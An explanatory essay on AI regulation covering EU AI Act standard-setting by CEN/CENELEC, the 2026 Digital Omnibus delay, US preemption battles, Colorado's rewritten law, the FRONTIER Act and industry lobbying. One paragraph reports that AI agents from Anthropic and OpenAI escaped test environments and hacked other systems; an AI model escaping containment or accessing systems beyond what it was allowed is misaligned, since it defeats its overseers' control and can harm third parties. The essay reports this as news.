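Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that supply much of the technical detail of the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Their members are national organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. A company gains a legal advantage by following these standards, whereas Responsible Care's codes had no legal force because chemical companies wrote them on their own initiative.

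Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps the police, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Companies that provide such systems must meet essential requirements, which the Act states in general terms. For example, they have to manage risks, use suitable data, let people oversee the system and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

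### How a private standard gains legal effect

EU product law has left details like this to harmonised standards since 1985. The European Commission explained the steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard. It made its first request for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025.
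2. A committee of experts writes a draft. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings and give advice, but they don't vote or write any of the text.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and the national standards organisations then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

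From then on, a company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The first AI Act standard to get this far, EN 18286, deals with quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows it can rely on the presumption for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The provider still has to show separately that its product is accurate enough.

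Standards matter all the more because most providers of high-risk systems can do the required assessment themselves, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove some other way that it complies with the law. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, points out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to prove compliance. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

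### What counts as bias

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much may remain.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Applicants on the shortlist | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 24 |
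| Chance of selection if qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of selection if unqualified | 20% | 9% |
| Chance of selection overall | 50% | 30% |

The system treats qualified applicants in both groups alike, so it is fair by that measure. But people in group A reach the shortlist far more often, and an unqualified person in group A is more than twice as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified person in group B. Better engineering can't satisfy every measure at once. If the employer wanted 40 people from each group, even a perfect system would have to include ten unqualified people from group B and leave out ten qualified people from group A.

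Somebody has to choose a measure and decide how large a gap to allow. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths that of the group with the highest rate. Group B's rate is only three-fifths of group A's, so this shortlist would fail. Public authorities set that threshold, whereas the EU AI Act leaves the standards committee to decide whether to set one at all.

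The committee can also avoid the choice by describing a procedure. A standard might require the provider to select a suitable measure of bias, test for it and record the result. The company that sells the software then decides what is fair. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards should discourage this somewhat, since it calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

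An employer whose hiring system meets a standard must still comply with European equality law. But few rejected applicants will know how the system treated other applicants, so many cases of bias may never reach a court.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It also added some people named in others' posts and a few from sources such as conference programmes.

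By January 2025 it had found 143 people. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16 percent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

The list was incomplete, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name. The count may overstate the share of consultants because, unlike civil servants, they win clients by advertising this kind of work. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect any group to report its membership more readily than others.

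The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that more than 200 experts were registered. It accepted that most participants came from industry, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that far more experts in law and fundamental rights were taking part than in other work on product safety.

A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. This and Corporate Europe Observatory's count could both be accurate if some consultants counted as independents. Without the consultants, company employees made up only 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. So whether industry has a majority may depend on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to disclose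 their clients publicly.

The membership of the national standards bodies is better evidence, because these bodies hold the votes and some of them publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, the Netherlands and Britain (whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit). Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager.

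The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but none of them has a vote. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for this, which has to cover every subject of European standards.

Large companies don't always get the standards they want. According to an expert on the committee, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for this subject. But the international standard mainly covers risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also judged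 it unsuitable, so public review and the committee's other experts prevented a weaker rule.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make the standards bodies publish minutes and their experts' affiliations, and to ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September. She noted in her letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

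In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission argued that a draft standard has no legal effect, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also said that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission did not have a list of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

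The legal point is reasonable, but in practice the committee has already settled the arguments over what a standard should contain by the time the public has a right to read it. People can comment on the finished draft during the public enquiry, but they can't see which companies asked for a particular clause or what alternatives the committee rejected.

The European Ombudsman considered that important questions about transparency remained open. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness.

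The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports her conclusion that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for greater transparency, and made several suggestions.

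This mostly vindicates the Commission, but the Ombudsman was judging how the Commission had done its job, not whether legislators should have given such choices to private bodies. The Commission had also approved its first AI Act standard only six weeks earlier, so there was little experience of the final review to go on. An Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, but legislators may soon be able to act on them. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation. Parliament and the member states could use it to require the publication of affiliations and minutes.

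### Why legislators rely on standards

The main argument for standards is expertise. Members of parliament can decide that a medical device must be accurate, but they are unlikely to know how to test one. Many of those who do work for companies that build such systems. The Commission told the Ombudsman that if it applied its usual conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, AI providers could not take part and the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs. The FAA has a similar reason for relying on Boeing's engineers.

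Standards also help companies that can't afford a large legal department, because following a published text is easier than guessing what "appropriate" means in each EU country. The body that represents small firms leads the working group for the quality management and risk management standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that experts from ANEC, the consumer organisation, were involved in EN 18286 from the start, and presents the result as a stronger safeguard against unsafe and unfair AI.

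Speed is a less convincing argument in this case. Before 1985, European governments tried to agree on technical details in the legislation itself, which could take a decade for a single type of product. But the AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, and its first standard took just over three years from request to adoption, though the drafters started while legislators were still changing the Act.

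The public also keeps more control over these standards than it had over the American swaps market after 2000. The Commission can refuse to approve a standard, and Parliament or any member state can formally object to one later. How effective these powers are depends on how well the Commission can judge the standards. It used to hire the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts, but decided to rely on its own staff for AI. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, a small group for such a broad subject, reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with their scope and level of detail.

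### The 2026 postponement

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, and by October of that year CEN and CENELEC were taking special measures to speed up EN 18286, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. Companies would therefore have had no approved standard to follow on 2 August.

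By then the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the deadline. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys now apply from 2 August 2028. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, Parliament and the Council cite the late arrival of standards and guidance and delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

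Elected representatives voted for the postponement, so the decision remained theirs. But because the standards committee was late, they had to choose between enforcing requirements that nobody had yet defined in detail and giving up more than a year of protection.

The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, and following these also creates a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay, but was not planning to use this power and might issue guidance instead. It may have lacked the staff to write good specifications, but the absence of public rules was still partly its own choice.

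Parliament and the Council prevented the standards bodies from gaining even more influence over the timetable. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as the latest possible, but the final law has fixed dates. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, companies therefore shouldn't count on another extension if the remaining standards are late.

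The 16-month delay will also have lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, with separate rules for systems that public authorities use. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after the duties begin without meeting them. Many of these exemptions may not last long because software companies update their products often, but the rule gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

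### Lobbying or lateness

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing down JTC 21 because they preferred international standards, over which they had more influence.

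The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence for this suspicion, since it held up work on quality management for more than a year. But it doesn't show that anyone wanted the delay for its own sake. The companies were trying to get a ready-made standard adopted, and the work would probably have gone faster if the other experts hadn't resisted.

Practical problems explain the postponement well. The standards were missing, and many governments had not set up their authorities, which was not the fault of a standards committee. Companies would have faced legal duties without knowing how to meet them, and in some countries they would have had no regulator to ask.

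Missing standards can't explain every change in the Omnibus. The law also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and simplified registration for certain systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and neither change depended on JTC 21's work. In the recitals, Parliament and the Council justify the first change by citing stakeholders' experience and the burden on smaller companies. Business pressure is a more likely explanation for both changes, and it probably also made legislators more willing to grant a long extension. This doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because reducing paperwork for small firms can also serve the public, and nobody has shown that the industry delayed the standards in order to get the law postponed.

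### What the EU did not postpone

The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stayed on schedule. The largest AI developers would probably have asked for relief from these rules first if they had controlled the outcome. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

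The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have been in force since February 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Omnibus added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Office can demand information, carry out inspections and accept binding commitments from companies. It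 can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a violation continues. These changes moved decisions from national authorities to an EU authority, not to companies. But strong legal powers did not stop the FAA from approving the 737 MAX, and the AI Office will need enough experts to use its own powers. In the recitals, Parliament and the Council urged the Commission to provide them.

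The Act may soon face its first big test. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could fine a developer over a released model but might have no power under the Act over damage a model causes while the developer is still testing it.

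## Congress, the states and the right to regulate AI

The United States has no comprehensive federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Several states have passed AI laws, and since 2025 much of the industry and the White House have pushed for federal action to override them. Congress can do this because the Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. If Congress replaces a state rule with its own, an elected body still makes the decision and voters can still change it, but if Congress only forbids the states to act, AI companies decide for themselves within the limits of general law.

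### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. According to EPIC, a privacy group, 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was going to lose.

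At least one more attempt in Congress failed before President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calls for a single "minimally burdensome" standard instead of "50 discordant" state ones. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws.

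The White House also pressured a Republican state legislature. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

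On 20 March the White House published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI or penalising developers when somebody else uses their product to break the law, AP reported. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their say over where data centres go. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once, but any bill would also need Democratic votes in the Senate.

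### Colorado rewrites its law

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. These companies would have had to guard against discriminatory results, assess their systems' impact and make disclosures to the state attorney general. Governor Jared Polis called for amendments when he signed the law. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports persistent criticism from technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates. Legislators couldn't agree on changes, so they postponed the law from February to June 2026.

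On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing among other things that the law forced companies to treat people differently by race and sex. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, who promised not to enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The court never ruled on the original law. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Polis signed it on 14 May.

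The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI wins an injunction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and they can ask for a human to reconsider it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new law drops the duties to prevent discrimination and assess impact, so it no longer requires anyone to check in advance whether, for example, hiring software rejects one group more than another. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

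It is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed to this. Polis had wanted a lighter law from the beginning, had set up a working group months before the lawsuit, and had supported the ten-year federal moratorium. The June deadline would have forced legislators to hurry anyway. The lawsuit probably strengthened the side that already wanted to cut the law back. Colorado's legislators approved the change almost unanimously, and they can still vote to change the law again.

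Seven weeks later, on 1 July, the FTC cited Colorado's abandoned law as an example of what federal law might forbid. The example appears in a proposed policy statement, which the FTC (2026) opened to public comment by a vote of 2 to 0. The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which a company may violate if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological reasons. If a state law makes a company alter truthful answers, the FTC argues, the company can't obey both laws, and the state law is "impliedly preempted" where the two conflict.

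The claim that a company can't obey both is the weak point, because a company that openly told its customers about the adjustment might not be deceiving anybody. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC has no authority to override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that it would violate free speech by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had been a statute.

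### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the most serious attempt at a statute, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, were among those that objected to its treatment of state laws (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Bullock, a legal researcher, judged it the best federal framework yet for frontier model safety, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

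Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the company:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
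- A large developer, with revenue above US$50 million and at least US$1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above US$5 billion and US$10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions were good enough. This organisation could see the company's internal records at any time.

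The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or US$1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge either. This system would be hard for any state to run, and it would address Stanger's complaint that private firms alone decide how to handle their most dangerous models.

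In return, Section 9 of the bill barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text was not public at the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead alone.

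### A ceiling and a minimum

Section 9 was originally a federal ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal law does. Trahan's revision would make it a floor, a minimum that states may exceed.

New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Congress could set its own deadline for the same incidents, either a longer one, such as 15 days, or a shorter one, such as 24 hours.

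| Federal deadline | New York under a ceiling | New York under a minimum | A state with no law of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling matters at first only if the federal rule is weaker than New York's. It also matters later, because a ceiling would prevent New York from tightening its deadline after an accident, even if Congress was slow to respond.

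Laws are harder to rank than deadlines because they differ in more than one way. If the federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident but covered near misses, and a state law allowed 72 hours but covered only incidents that had hurt someone, neither would clearly protect people better. Somebody would have to decide which law was stronger overall or compare them clause by clause, and that would probably mean years of litigation. Companies are right to worry that a federal minimum would provide less certainty than it appears to.

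### One national rule

Companies usually build one model for the whole country, so a strict law in California can change a product that people use in Ohio. This is a mild case of political displacement, because Ohioans can't vote out California's legislators, and a national law would fix it. This argument for a national law is strongest against state laws that change what a model does for everybody. It is weaker against a duty to report accidents to New York, which leaves the product in Ohio unchanged.

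The industry usually objects to state AI laws because of their cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He says such conflicts burden small businesses most, and that these businesses may pull out of some states.

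That is a good reason to harmonise laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and lenders, but a poor one to override state laws on frontier safety, which place their heaviest duties on a few companies that can afford lawyers in every state. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about US$600 billion by 2035, but US$561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

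### The case for waiting

Dickinson's argument for relying on general law is a reason for both Congress and the states to hold back. Dickinson warns that legislators can't foresee how a technology will develop, so a premature rule can lock in early designs. New law, in this view, should be "rare, modest, and general". Colorado's experience offers some support for this view. Its legislators passed a complicated law in 2024, spent two years trying to fix it and replaced it before it had applied to anyone.

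However, the same uncertainty is also a reason to oppose a ten-year moratorium. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can know in 2025 that states won't need to act by 2035. A legislature that chooses to wait can change its mind the next year, unless a moratorium requires it to persuade Congress first. Fiefia made this point about a proposed freeze of only three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, signed a letter against that freeze, predicting that companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

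### The case for the states

States can also try out rules before Congress imposes them nationwide. Lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, found that the June federal draft appeared to draw on frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, it would have had fewer state laws to draw on in 2026. Six months after the executive order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating despite federal pressure. Republican-controlled Texas has an AI law with bipartisan support that would lose some of its provisions under the White House's framework.

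A second regulator can also catch what the first misses. Congress exempted swaps from both the CFTC's rules and state gaming laws in 2000, so there was no second regulator to notice AIG's swaps. EPIC director Alan Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts.

On frontier safety, a federal minimum looks like the better choice for now. The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency powers would be valuable, but they are untested, and a ceiling would make the whole country depend on them. The case for a ceiling would be stronger after a federal regulator had worked competently for a few years. For the much larger number of companies that merely use AI, the cost of complying with 50 different laws is a more serious objection to a federal minimum, and a uniform rule might well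 be worth some loss of state control.

### Studies of industry influence

AI companies clearly try to influence these decisions, but how far they succeed is much harder to measure. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to missing, weak or lopsided regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, more than named lobbying and other advocacy. Their answers help show where to look for influence, but 17 people's impressions can't establish how often it occurs.

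In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, political donations and officials taking industry jobs, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from researchers' existing collection of articles about capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits. Two people read each article separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

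They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common justification, in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues say the study doesn't measure the extent of capture, and its details show why. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying turned up in 40 percent of the first collection but 3 percent of the Reuters stories, so the totals depend heavily on which articles were included. The list of mechanisms is also very broad, including hyping a technology, complaining about unfair rules, and governments repeating the industry's framing. Executive Order 14365 would count under the last of these, and so would Greenspan's speeches on derivatives, even though he seems to have believed what he said. Carpenter and Moss's test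 for capture is much stricter and requires proof of intent, among other things.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to federal agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. This counts against the idea that companies are swamping regulators with technical material, but it doesn't rule out influence through private meetings or campaign donations, which wouldn't appear in public comments.

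The xAI lawsuit shows how hard it is to prove that political donations buy government help. Musk gave US$250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, and in 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department sided with his company against Colorado. Voters have good reason to be suspicious, but nobody has shown that the money bought the administration's help, and the administration had announced four months earlier that it would challenge such laws.

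### The 2026 midterm elections

Companies and their investors also used super PACs to influence who would sit in the next Congress. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. NDTV Profit reports that it spent at least US$54 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter regulation and spent more than US$63 million by its own count.

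Public First also has money from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it US$1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, and stricter rules written by winning candidates backed by Public First would deserve the same scrutiny as lighter rules written by those backed by Leading the Future.

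The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost. Leading the Future spent about US$8 million against him, and Public First spent about US$15 million supporting him. His loss does not prove that the industry can punish a legislator who regulates it. The side that wanted regulation spent almost twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

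The defeat could still deter politicians who never face such a campaign themselves. A state legislator might now hesitate to sponsor an AI bill, just as people in Gary kept quiet about air pollution because they anticipated how U.S. Steel would react. So far there is more evidence of the opposite effect. The campaign against Bores mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of US$25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

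In the general election on 3 November, Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races for Congress, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit counted, while its rival, Public First, won 10 of 17. But Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which its candidates would have won anyway. By late October, the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was more than US$4 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

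Winning candidates also didn't always support their backers' policies. Leading the Future spent over US$2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

Voters had a more direct say on the data centres that house AI computers. On the same day, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The results show that the industry can lose badly when the public decides a question directly. But people had local reasons for their votes, such as electricity prices, so the results don't measure opinion on frontier safety or state AI laws. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

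### Does the result refute the capture thesis?

AI companies do not always get what they want from American politics. The Senate rejected the moratorium, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked for a veto. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, won both houses of Congress, and the main House bill then moved towards protecting state laws. Trahan has not said that the election caused the change, but the timing suggests it helped.

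The evidence still supports a more modest version of the thesis, that companies can often prevent or weaken a rule even when the public wants one. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet at the end of 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law, Utah's bill had failed, and Colorado's law had lost its central duty. The industry wanted all of these outcomes, though it had help from a sympathetic White House and, in Colorado, from real flaws in the law. Companies can also appeal directly to the President, as Nvidia did over chip exports, and a change of majority in Congress would not stop them.

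The election doesn't remove the obstacles to a federal law either. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 67 votes, including at least 11 from Republicans. At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

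Deadlock in Congress can also work against the industry. After 1974, employers only had to keep Congress from revising ERISA, because its clause overriding state rules was already law. AI companies that want to override state laws need Congress to pass a new law, which a determined minority can also block. While Congress does nothing, the states keep their power to regulate AI unless the courts accept the administration's arguments. One court has refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in the spring (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

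## AI developers' own safety rules

While Congress has been unable to agree on a law, frontier developers have been deciding for themselves how dangerous a model can be before they hold it back. In a typical safety framework, a developer names a dangerous ability, describes tests for it and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until filters reliably block requests for that help.

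OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

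OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges which safeguards are sufficient, and it can amend all of these rules. Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks, because a test that was hard for 2023 models may be useless for 2026 models. But that freedom also lets a company weaken a commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive.

### From the White House to Seoul

Safety frameworks grew out of promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, reporting what the models could do and protecting the model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

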